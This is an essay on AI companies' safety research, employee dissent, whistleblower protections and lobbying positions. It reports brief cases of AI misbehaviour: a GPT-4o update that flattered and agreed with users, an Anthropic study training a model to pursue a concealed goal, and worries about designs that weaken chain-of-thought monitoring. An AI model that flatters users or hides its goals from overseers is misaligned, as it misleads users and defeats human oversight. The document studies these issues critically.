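The data are also getting old. The peer-reviewed version, *Real-world gaps in AI governance research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2026), still stops in March 2025. The closest thing to a newer company-level count is *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026), which searched the technical reports and system cards of seven model families, including GPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, from 2022 to 2025. Discrimination, harmful content, malicious use and factual errors appeared widely, while damage to users' thinking or mental health appeared much less widely.

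This is compatible with the finding of Strauss and colleagues that company interest in bias has faded, because a system card can report a standard bias test without anyone at the company doing new research on bias. Chalkidis and Søgaard counted a topic if a developer discussed it, tested for it or said it intended to deal with it, which is a much lower bar than publishing a paper.

### Why work before release suits a company

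Delaney and colleagues asked whether research on each topic would help a company's reputation, help the company comply with regulation, or make its models more useful. Research on human feedback does well on all three. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly, began as a safety technique and also turned language models into assistants that people would pay for. Testing before release lets a company tell customers and regulators that it has checked its model, and a company that designs its own tests can influence how hard they are to pass.

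A company benefits less from studying a model already in use than from testing one before release. Suppose it studies a million conversations and discovers that its chatbot gives worse medical advice to people who write poor English. It can fix the fault, but it has also produced evidence for anyone who wants to sue. If it finds the same fault before release, it can fix the model before anyone gets hurt and describe the fix in the system card. Strauss and colleagues call the companies' secrecy about user data an economically rational response to litigation risk and competition.

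The sycophancy episode of spring 2025 shows that a company can research a risk without using that research in its release decisions. An update to OpenAI's GPT-4o model made it flatter and agree with users to an absurd degree. OpenAI's review found that it had given more weight to trials in which users liked the new version than to the misgivings of its expert testers. It also had research under way on emotional reliance, but had not made that research part of its decisions about release. The AI Disclosures Project blamed commercial pressure. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert thought it was an honest technical mistake, because OpenAI's culture favours useful answers over keeping people hooked. The project replied that the company had still hurried the update out because it was competing for market share. OpenAI's account is consistent with either explanation, since a sincere wish to please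 users and a commercial wish to keep them would both have been reasons to trust the user trials.

Incentives do not always predict what companies study. Delaney and colleagues expected little growth in research on model organisms, small models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study the problem, because such work might alarm the public, encourage regulation and make it easier for a court to find the company negligent. Anthropic has since published a good deal of this research. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), for example, its researchers trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked teams of investigators to identify it. Either Anthropic's staff wanted to do this work despite the incentives, or Anthropic benefits more from a reputation for candour about danger than Delaney and colleagues assumed.

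### Other explanations for the pattern

Companies' research advantages explain a lot of their alignment work, but not the shortage of research on models in use. Companies can see inside their own models and can afford to train new ones, so alignment and interpretability come naturally to them, while a university can study bias or misinformation from outside. Companies have an even bigger advantage in studying models in use, because only they hold the full records of what people ask and how the models answer. If advantage decided what companies study, they would lead this field. Privacy law and promises to customers limit what they can do with the records, but a company can publish totals without exposing anyone's conversations, and Anthropic built a tool called Clio for this kind of analysis.

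Companies could be doing research that they keep secret. This would explain gaps in published work on robustness, where publication could help an attacker. It is a weaker explanation for gaps in medicine or hiring, because a paper on biased advice would reveal little that helps hackers or rivals. The remaining reason to keep such a paper secret is that it would embarrass the company or help someone sue it, in which case the company's incentives explain the secrecy too.

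Many people at these companies also believe that catastrophe is the most important risk, and Strauss and colleagues accept that this belief, as well as commerce, has shaped research priorities. Interpretability research is good evidence of the belief's influence. It accounted for almost a quarter of the papers in the 2024 mapping, even though customers barely notice progress in it, and most of those papers came from Anthropic, the company that talks most about catastrophe. Delaney and colleagues thought this might reflect Anthropic's values and history more than incentives that all companies share, though impressive interpretability work also helps with hiring.

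But people whose main worry was AI systems escaping human control should also have been writing about control and about groups of AI agents. Delaney and colleagues found no research on either, and Strauss and colleagues noted the lack of research on the safety of agents even as companies rushed to sell them. Both topics were new, so this absence is weak evidence by itself. Still, the largest share of research was on human feedback, the topic people would work on whether they feared catastrophe or wanted a better product.

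Academic habit may influence which safety research companies do as much as anything inside the companies. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) analysed 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found two largely separate communities. One works on safety, meaning deception by AI systems and threats to human survival, and the other on ethics, meaning bias and present harms. Most links in the paper's network were between members of the same community (83.1% by its measure). Companies that recruit mainly from the safety community will inherit its interests even if no manager steers them.

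In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) studied 69,290 papers from across the whole field, published at ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety's share of papers grew from 0.5% to 6.4%, overtaking ethics. Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned direct harms to society, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. The gap exists partly because Silva defined ethics as research on harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy, and safety as research on controlling and securing highly capable systems. The growth matters more here because, as the safety community expands, a larger share of AI research has its blind spots, in universities as well as companies.

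The best reason not to blame company incentives for the whole gap is that universities also devote only 6% of their papers to high-risk uses and harms. Academics lack the data, and slow, diffuse harms are hard to study in a publishable experiment. Incentives are a more convincing explanation for the differences between the two groups, especially that companies work on accuracy at twice the universities' rate and on medicine and misinformation at much lower rates.

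### What a mixed group put on its list

Comparing a company's research agenda with a list that companies didn't draw up alone can show what the agenda leaves out. In April 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for technical safety research. Eight academics drafted the result, *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), and revised it after comments from the participants. The participants included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, as well as government officials, university researchers and campaigners, all giving their own views rather than their employers'.

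The list has three parts: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and intervening in systems after they are built. Alignment and testing are prominent, as they are in the companies' papers, but three of the thirteen headings concern the world around the model. One covers measuring and forecasting effects on society, such as changes to jobs, misinformation and privacy, partly through field tests. Another covers monitoring the wider system of companies, users and models, and the third covers helping the economy and other institutions adapt to AI.

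Company researchers therefore took part in a process that named these topics as priorities, which makes ignorance an unlikely reason for the thin published record. The comparison supports little more than that, because Song and colleagues did not say how much money or effort each topic deserved, and they could list a topic without committing the millions that a research team costs. Their list also drew on research agendas from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so it isn't wholly independent of the companies. It covers only technical research, so liability and ownership fall outside its scope.

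Chalkidis and Søgaard think two more risks, deskilling and addiction, have been overlooked. Deskilling means losing an ability, such as writing or critical thinking, by handing the task to an AI system. Addiction means a dependence on the system that the user finds hard to give up. Among roughly 18,000 papers at leading technical conferences in 2025, they found ten on threats to cognition and mental health. They found only two papers on addiction and none on deskilling.

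Chalkidis and Søgaard offer five reasons, which they say rest heavily on their own perception. The law already covers hate speech and illegal content, so companies have to deal with them. Harmful text is easy to recognise, whereas the loss of a skill may take years to show. Researchers prefer problems on which they can make quick progress, and academics follow industry's lead. The fifth reason is commercial. One remedy Chalkidis and Søgaard propose is to design assistants that encourage people to use them less, and few companies would pay for research that would reduce their own sales if it succeeded.

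The other reasons may still matter more than this one. Most researchers at a conference on fairness and accountability, which welcomes criticism of the industry, have no chatbot product to sell, yet factual errors were also the main topic there.

Slow harms may also be left out of companies' safety frameworks, the policies that set out which dangers a developer will monitor and how it will respond. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that companies typically track between two and four kinds of risk, such as cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons, and rarely explain why they leave others out. OpenAI and Meta do publish their criteria, which include that a risk must be severe and measurable and that its harm must be instantaneous or irremediable. A gradual loss of skill across a population would be unlikely to qualify, however large it became.

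### The dispute over OpenAI's economists

Outsiders depend on people who were there to learn whether a company dropped a project because its results were unwelcome, since a count of papers can't show this. WIRED's December 2025 article *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into Advocacy* reported that Tom Cunningham, an economist, told colleagues when he left OpenAI that the research team was caught between rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocate. It also cited four people close to the matter, who said that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish findings about the harm AI might do to the economy.

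OpenAI rejected this account. It said it had appointed a chief economist and widened its economic research, which was meant to help the public understand disruption as well as benefits. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, had told staff in an internal message that the company should not avoid hard subjects. But he argued that because OpenAI was putting AI into the world, people expected it to build solutions as well as publish research on the problems.

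Kwon's argument is reasonable as a description of a company's duties. But a firm that no longer wanted to publish bad news could be expected to make the same argument, so it can't settle the matter. OpenAI had published uncomfortable research before. *GPTs are GPTs* (2023) estimated that language models could affect at least a tenth of the work tasks of about 80% of American workers. If OpenAI later became less willing to publish such research, that would fit the pattern of companies becoming more guarded as the stakes rise, but WIRED's account rests mainly on unhappy people, most of them anonymous. A list of the projects the team had started and what became of each would be much better evidence. Medicine has such lists because researchers have to register many drug trials before they begin.

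### What medicine has measured

Drug companies pay for much of the research on their own drugs, and medical researchers have studied the consequences for decades. The most thorough review of how sponsorship relates to results is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), by Andreas Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. It combined 75 papers that had compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37), so if 50 in every 100 other studies reported this, about 64 in every 100 sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51).

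Sponsored drug studies did no worse than others on the usual checks of quality, and they did slightly better at keeping patients and doctors unaware of who was getting which treatment. The bias therefore seems to enter through choices those checks don't cover, such as comparing the sponsor's drug with a weak alternative or publishing only some of the results. The conclusions of sponsored studies also matched their results less closely. A reader who checked only whether each AI safety paper was technically sound could miss the same kind of bias.

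*The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda* (2018), by Alice Fabbri and colleagues, offers a closer parallel to papers on company research agendas. It reviews 36 articles on how sponsors affect the choice of research questions. Nineteen compared topics by source of funding and showed that industry favours research on products and activities it can sell. Seven used companies' internal documents, which revealed deliberate efforts to steer whole fields towards topics that would help the companies in court or in policy debates. The other ten asked researchers themselves, who were generally aware of the risk. The articles measured too many different things for Fabbri and colleagues to combine into one effect size like Lundh's, so the influence on agendas is well documented but its strength is less certain.

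The finding about research agendas applies fairly well to AI. In both industries, the organisation that chooses the research questions also sells the product, and research that improves the product gets done first. An AI company arguably has a greater conflict of interest than a drug company that funds a university hospital, because the AI company employs the researchers and they often own its shares.

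Lundh's numbers do not apply to AI safety research. A drug trial tests whether a treatment works, and other people can run trials of the same treatment for comparison. Safety papers rarely address a question with such a clear favourable answer. A drug company hardly ever gains by reporting that its product is dangerous, but an AI company that reports alarming behaviour in its own model may look honest and may also advertise the model's capabilities. The direction of any bias is therefore harder to predict.

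Strauss and colleagues point out that AI regulation has no equivalent to the independent testing and compulsory disclosure in the drug, car and aviation industries. But an outsider can test a released chatbot for the price of a subscription, while a drug trial costs millions. That makes company papers' errors about a model's answers easier to catch, but not their errors about its effects on millions of users.

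### Company money in universities

Universities are the obvious place to fill any gaps in company research, provided they don't depend on the same companies. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla compared large technology companies with the tobacco companies that once funded academics to cast doubt on the dangers of smoking. The Abdallas looked up the funding of computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. Among the AI researchers whose funding they could trace, more than half had received money from a large technology company.

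That figure shows how common the connection is but doesn't measure its effect. It covers grants of any size at any time in a career, so a professor who once accepted a small award counts the same as one whose whole laboratory depends on a company. The tobacco comparison is also somewhat unfair, since tobacco companies hid a danger their own scientists had established, while AI companies often warn publicly about theirs.

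*The Elephant in the Room* (2023), by Mohamed Abdalla and colleagues, analysed 78,187 papers on language processing and found that industry's presence among authors grew by 180% between 2017 and 2022. A few companies accounted for most of the papers and also supported academics through grants and internships. In *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Chesterman and Loy (2026) argue that the centre of AI research has moved decisively to private laboratories, which have the data, computing power and engineers that universities lack. They advise universities to specialise in judging whether research is reliable rather than compete at the frontier.

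Companies can influence academics without paying them. Strauss and colleagues found that company papers had received about 120,000 citations and university papers about 79,000, although universities had published more than twice as many papers. After allowing for topic, a company paper had about 4.5 times the odds of being among the most cited 1%. Young academics who want attention therefore have good reason to work on what companies work on. Company papers deserve some of their citations, since a laboratory that builds the leading models will often produce the most useful papers, but citation counts don't show how much is due to merit and how much to imitation.

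The people who count company papers also have interests. Strauss and colleagues took money from foundations, including the Omidyar Network, and their main recommendation is that companies should open their data to outside researchers like themselves. Their figures may still be sound. Comparing how academics with and without company grants answer the same question, a method used in medicine, is a better test of whether money matters than a list of anyone's funders.

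## What employees can say in public and to outsiders

Employees know a lot about their companies that never appears in published papers. Their contracts, their shares and the company's rules affect whether they tell outsiders, and each suppresses different criticisms.

### Contracts, shares and company rules

A confidentiality duty forbids employees to reveal company information, such as the design of a model. Any firm with trade secrets needs one, and an AI developer also has to keep dangerous details from attackers. But the duty restricts evidence more than opinion. An employee may be free to say that AI could kill everyone but not to reveal the test result that convinced them, so the public can't check the claim.

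A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism of the company, even if the criticism is true and reveals no secrets. Suppose 40 people leave a company in a year, 20 of them unhappy with its safety work and 20 content with it. If 18 of the critics sign such a clause, a journalist who calls all 40 will hear from 20 contented people and two critics, so critics will make up about 9% of the people who talk instead of half.

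Company shares are a less obvious reason for employees to stay quiet. Employees usually earn them in stages, a process called vesting, and lose the unvested part if they leave or are fired. A worried employee therefore has a reason to delay resigning and to avoid trouble in the meantime. Former employees who hold vested shares also have a reason not to say anything that would lower the share price.

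Many companies review their employees' research before letting them publish it. This review suppresses findings more than opinions, and outsiders rarely learn when it does. According to The American Bazaar, Tom Cunningham made his complaint about OpenAI's economic research in an internal message, so the public would not have heard about it if nobody had passed it on.

Companies also restrict what staff may tell outside safety groups. In October 2026 Anthropic told its employees to share information with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, except for certain categories, such as model architectures (the models' internal designs), that it considered too likely to leak. Employees who know the exceptions can talk freely about everything else. If the rules are vague, a cautious employee will say less than the company would allow, and an evaluator may take the silence to mean there was nothing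 to report.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In 2024, OpenAI's exit terms put departing employees' shares at risk if they refused to sign a non-disparagement clause. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that Daniel Kokotajlo, a departing researcher, risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to promise never to disparage the company. The promise was in the exit paperwork, so current employees would not have found it in their own contracts. OpenAI backed down after press coverage and said it would not take back vested equity. Critics say Anthropic also put non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements and dropped them only after the OpenAI scandal.

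OpenAI's change of course suggests that, because of bad publicity, the clause was hurting the company more than the criticism it prevented would have. Executives who had never looked closely at the paperwork might also have dropped the clause out of embarrassment.

Dropping the clause left the confidentiality duties in place. In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that AI companies "have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" (quoted in Axios, *OpenAI insiders' call*, 2024). They also said that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns, and that whistleblower laws didn't help because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. That August the Republican senator Chuck Grassley wrote to Sam Altman about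 OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements. Grassley (2024) cited press reports in which employees said OpenAI had "squeezed" its safety procedures to launch GPT-4o, so some specific criticism was reaching the public through journalists.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In early September 2026, he announced on X that he was leaving and wrote, "Neither company is acting responsibly." He thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped how much was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were racing anyway because they believed no competitor would be as careful. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026).

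Coxon had worked at Anthropic for only four months, and shares there start to vest after six. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left with none, so he had nothing to gain from talking up the company's value. He still held equity in OpenAI, but he had criticised that company too, which makes money a poor explanation for his warning.

He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead. He worried about what it would do later, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. His posts are good evidence of what some researchers believe, but they don't identify a particular failure at Anthropic, and four months is a short time to find one. This kind of warning is also the easiest to give under a confidentiality agreement.

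*Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) reports that two senior colleagues who still worked at Anthropic publicly agreed with parts of what the researcher said. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science work, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads its Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more worried, and that commercial pressure was one reason companies kept building.

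Anthropic evidently lets its staff talk about extinction, which may even help its reputation for caution. Hubinger's admission that the company has no plan is harder to explain as marketing, so it is better evidence of how free he is to speak.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang worked on safety at OpenAI. Before joining, Korbak and Balesni led a 2025 paper on monitoring a model's chain of thought, and Wang was one of the co-authors. The chain of thought is the working notes that a reasoning model writes before it answers, which help people catch misbehavior. In 2026 the three warned colleagues about new designs that might make models more capable but harder to understand or control.

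The fullest account of what happened next is a Wall Street Journal report, republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni circulated it inside OpenAI and helped write a similar one. He says he shared the new version with Greenblatt, without company secrets, after OpenAI authorised him to discuss it. Meanwhile, METR was investigating the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for the investigation, and Greenblatt was helping under contract. The two talked on OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

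On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the leaker. Its security team asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to disappear. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker, but Greenblatt denies giving the site any confidential information. On 1 October, about a week after the phone checks, OpenAI dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings.

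The researchers believe that OpenAI punished them for their safety work. In a post reproduced by The Indian Express (2026), Korbak wrote that the company told him, only verbally, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He thought the real reason was that he had spent months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. He had also complained internally that METR would not get enough access.

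Balesni said OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking. He wrote that OpenAI had fired the three safety researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

Wang said OpenAI's stated reason in her case was that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. The company had given her access for recruiting, and she said she had asked it to remove that access nearly a year earlier. By her account, she opened a sensitive message by mistake in September, reported it at once and told nobody what it contained. All three deny ever giving OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company. Korbak defended the disappearing messages as basic security practice in Silicon Valley.

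OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reported that the company told NPR each of the three had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. After the researchers published a letter, OpenAI's research leaders wrote in a public statement on 9 October that they had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". They said OpenAI encouraged critical debate, forgave good-faith mistakes and had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. A spokeswoman later said the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said OpenAI did not object to Wang's email access itself, but did not explain what it did object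 to.

Some of the evidence favours OpenAI. The three had openly criticised the company or the industry while they worked there. thezvi recorded a post in which Korbak said he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so. If OpenAI wanted to punish outspokenness alone, it could have done so earlier.

However, the dismissals came soon after the researchers had pressed for more outside access and for limits on designs OpenAI might want to build. They also resemble earlier disputes. In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak, although he said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. In January 2026 it dismissed a senior safety executive who had objected to a product launch a few weeks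 earlier. OpenAI accused her of sexual discrimination, which she denies, and said her objections were unrelated to the decision.

The firing could also have been a mistake, rather than retaliation or a justified dismissal. Balesni said that part of him wished it had been "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep", as quoted in The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

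Outsiders can't settle this from the public statements. OpenAI did not identify the information that the researchers had mishandled or describe the further breach of trust. An employer can have sound legal and ethical reasons for keeping such details private, so its silence is weak evidence either way. If no copies of the deleted messages exist, neither side can use them to show whether the researchers kept the company's secrets. It would be most useful to know whether OpenAI has been more lenient with less critical employees who did the same things, but outsiders don't know that either.

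### The researchers' letter and what followed

On 8 October the three published a four-page letter to OpenAI's board members and safety bodies. They asked the company to keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors and not to use the dismissals as a reason to pull back. They also asked it to preserve people's ability to monitor its most advanced models, to keep its safety researchers in open contact with the rest of the field, and to set clear rules on how employees may work with outside groups. According to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, they described their former colleagues as afraid to speak.

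OpenAI replied that it agreed with the requests ("strongly agreed", in an internal memo) and said publicly that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. As thezvi pointed out, OpenAI would have said it agreed whether or not it meant it. Clear written rules on outside contact would be better evidence of sincerity. Later in October, OpenAI announced that it had run a pilot with embedded researchers from METR and Redwood, so it had not simply cut METR off. However, METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share.

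The dismissals could silence other employees even if OpenAI had good reasons for them. As a hypothetical example, an employee with $2 million in unvested shares who thinks that talking to an evaluator carries a 2% chance of being fired faces an expected loss of $40,000. If the dismissals raise that estimate to 10%, the expected loss rises to $200,000. The employee doesn't know what the three did wrong, if anything, and so can't be sure of avoiding it. Korbak said that former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to outsiders. His account is second-hand and he is a party to the dispute, but one would expect employees to react this way.

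On 29 October, twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar of Texas, asked Altman to promise not to dismiss employees who share safety information. They also asked what the three employees had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissing them, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. They wanted answers by 13 November.

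### How much dissent gets out

Many employees criticise the industry openly. "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter calling for ways to deliberately slow AI development, appeared in July 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, with signatures from more than 1,100 AI company employees. More than 1,300 had later signed, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Wang, who signed the letter, counted 1,385 other signatories and guessed that they made up 8–10% of all employees at frontier developers, which implies a total workforce of roughly 14,000 to 17,000.

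So many signatures are strong evidence that the companies don't suppress all dissent. But a company can hardly fire hundreds of people for signing the same letter, so each of them takes less of a risk than a lone critic. They were also asking for a slowdown across the industry, which they could do without accusing their own employer of a particular failure. Of the 90% or so who didn't sign, some will have disagreed and others may have been afraid, but the count doesn't show how many were in each group.

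Specific criticism is harder to make public. Casar and his colleagues, citing The New York Times, wrote that two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. OpenAI did not mention those warnings when it answered an earlier letter from Casar on 31 August. If the report is right, the employees had information that outsiders could have used before the attack, but the public learned of it only afterwards.

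### What whistleblower law covers

Whistleblower laws forbid employers to retaliate against people who report certain kinds of wrongdoing. The United States has no single federal law for this. Sayidali and colleagues explain that the Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but only those made by government employees. Private-sector employees must rely on laws tied to particular offences, or on state laws that mostly protect reports of illegal conduct.

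California's frontier AI law, SB 53, goes further by protecting an employee who discloses a catastrophic risk even if the company has broken no other law. Sayidali and colleagues put the threshold at more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. The Hugging Face attack did little damage, so an employee who had foreseen exactly that attack might not have been protected. They would have had to argue that the same weakness could lead to far greater harm.

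The main federal proposal is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Grassley introduced in May 2025. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who reasonably believe they are reporting a security vulnerability, a breach of federal law, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger. They would have six years to bring a claim but would receive no financial reward, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Grassley tried to get the Senate to pass the bill without a recorded vote in late September 2026, but it was still pending in early November. He and the Democratic senator Chris Coons had also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass.

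Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, could affect California's rules. It would require safety plans, incident reports and outside reviews from developers, and would replace state frontier safety laws with federal ones, according to the office of Lori Trahan, who co-wrote it (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By 1 December, Trahan was reworking the bill to override only state laws that are less strict (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The effect on SB 53's whistleblower protections would depend on the final wording.

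Even Grassley's bill would not cover much of what employees complain about. Cunningham objected to research going unpublished and Coxon to racing. Neither is obviously illegal or a specific danger that an official could investigate. Whistleblower laws also mainly cover reports to managers or the government, so an employee who tells a nonprofit evaluator about a worrying test result, or posts about it on X, may have no protection.

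The three researchers OpenAI dismissed would face another difficulty in a retaliation case, because they say they never disclosed any secrets. To win, they would probably have to show that OpenAI dismissed them for raising concerns at work and that its stated reasons were a pretext. Most of the evidence for that, if it exists, is in OpenAI's files.

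## Which reforms companies support and which they oppose

AI companies publish many of their positions on legislation, so outsiders can compare rival companies' positions on the same law and see whether one company's position has changed over time.

In June 2026 OpenAI (2026) released a public policy agenda, and Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* set out what Anthropic wanted. In September Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, called for mandatory national rules in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. In October Politico reported that Anthropic had been quietly showing members of Congress its own draft bill, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

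Among outsiders, the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants mandatory incident reports, liability rules and a government power to halt the release of catastrophically risky models, as Lau and colleagues report. In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing a proposed three-year freeze on state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

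In the table, "no position found" means that the company's 2026 documents don't contain one. A dash means that the company may or may not have a position. Years before 2026 mark older positions, which may have changed.

| Reform | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google and Meta | Outside advocates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency duties | Supports the California, New York and Illinois laws | Helped to pass the same laws | Google signed the EU's code of practice in 2025; Meta refused | Leadership Now Project wants mandatory incident reports |
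| Outside audits | Supports; would prefer one federal system | Supports mandatory testing by approved third parties | Both signed a voluntary accord that includes an outside auditor | Academic critics want independent audits |
| Testing before release, with power to block | Wants mandatory federal evaluations; no position found on a power to block | Supports; its draft bill requires a court order | Both opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024 | Leadership Now Project wants a power to halt releases |
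| Licensing | Altman proposed it in 2023; no position found in 2026 | Wants rules like those for aircraft, but doesn't call them licensing | Google argued against a single AI regulator in 2023; Meta – | A bill from Sanders and Casar would pause advanced development until a federal agency exists |
| Strict liability or compulsory insurance | No position found | No position found | Google argued in 2025 that developers shouldn't answer for customers' misuse; Meta – | Leadership Now Project wants liability rules; some researchers want compulsory insurance |
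| Whistleblower rights | Supports, as part of the state laws | Supports; included in its draft bill | – | Want a federal law |
| Federal law that overrides state law | Supports for frontier safety, once there is a comprehensive federal law | Draft bill would override several kinds of state rule | Google asked for it in 2025; a trade group for both campaigns for it | 203 state lawmakers opposed a three-year freeze |
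| Limits on computing power | No cap; wants shared standards for when development should slow or stop | Wants tighter controls on chip sales to China; no domestic cap | Google complained in 2025 about the burden of export rules; Meta – | – |
| Antitrust action | No position found | No position found | Both have fought antitrust suits over their older businesses | Academic critics accuse the industry of evading antitrust law |
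| Public ownership | Suggests public wealth funds | Suggests taxes and capital accounts for citizens | – | – |

### What the companies leave out

OpenAI and Anthropic largely agree about transparency, audits and whistleblowers. Both already publish safety frameworks and test their models before release, so a law that required both would cost them little. They say much less about reforms that would change who pays for an accident or who owns the company.

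Silence is only weak evidence of opposition, since a policy team can't comment on everything. But there were bills that companies could have commented on. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists two that would let victims sue over hacking by AI agents, one from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy and one from Representative Lori Trahan.

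A company might also fear liability less because its shareholders can lose no more than the company is worth. If a company worth $2 trillion caused $5 trillion of damage, they would lose at most $2 trillion. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof because it can't pay what a court would order. It therefore has too little reason to prevent the largest accidents. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues for a narrow mandate that would require a few large developers to buy insurance against catastrophes, ideally from a specialised insurer they owned jointly. They could not each set up a captive, an insurer owned by the company it insures.

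The insurer would then have a financial reason to inspect the developers, charge more for riskier conduct and pay for safety research. But Trout acknowledges that insurers have sometimes charged too little to win customers, or encouraged box-ticking. He also works for an AI insurance company that could profit from a mandate, although it did not pay for the research.

OpenAI has gone further on ownership than one might expect. Its June agenda mentions public wealth funds, and Lehane told Axios (2026) in May that government and AI companies had become so interdependent that a new public-private hybrid might have to manage them. He compared sharing AI wealth to the way Alaska shares oil revenue with its residents. A fund like this would give citizens income from AI but no vote on what a company builds. Lehane also said the companies could get crushed by bad politics if they didn't share their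 gains, so he presented the idea partly as protection for the industry.

### Anthropic's move from disclosure to testing

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers of the most expensive models take precautions against catastrophes and let the state sue those that didn't. After lawmakers made some of the changes Anthropic had asked for, the company told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, without fully endorsing it. Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

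Amodei explained the company's hesitation in a June 2026 essay. In 2023 and 2024, he wrote, Anthropic expected serious risks but didn't know what form they would take, so a detailed law might have forced companies to do useless work while missing the real danger. He had seen this problem in Anthropic's own voluntary policy, where rules that hardly mattered could take up 95% of the compliance effort, and such mistakes are harder to correct in a law than in a voluntary policy.

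Anthropic supported transparency laws first, reasoning that disclosure would produce the evidence for better-targeted rules later. It helped to pass SB 53 in California and the RAISE Act in New York in 2025, and SB 315 in Illinois in early 2026. These laws emphasise public reporting on catastrophic risks and safety incidents, and protection for whistleblowers.

By June 2026 Amodei thought the evidence had arrived, above all from Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking abilities alarmed governments and banks. He wanted approved third parties to test every model above a threshold of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Under his proposal, the government could block a model that failed. He compared this to how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft.

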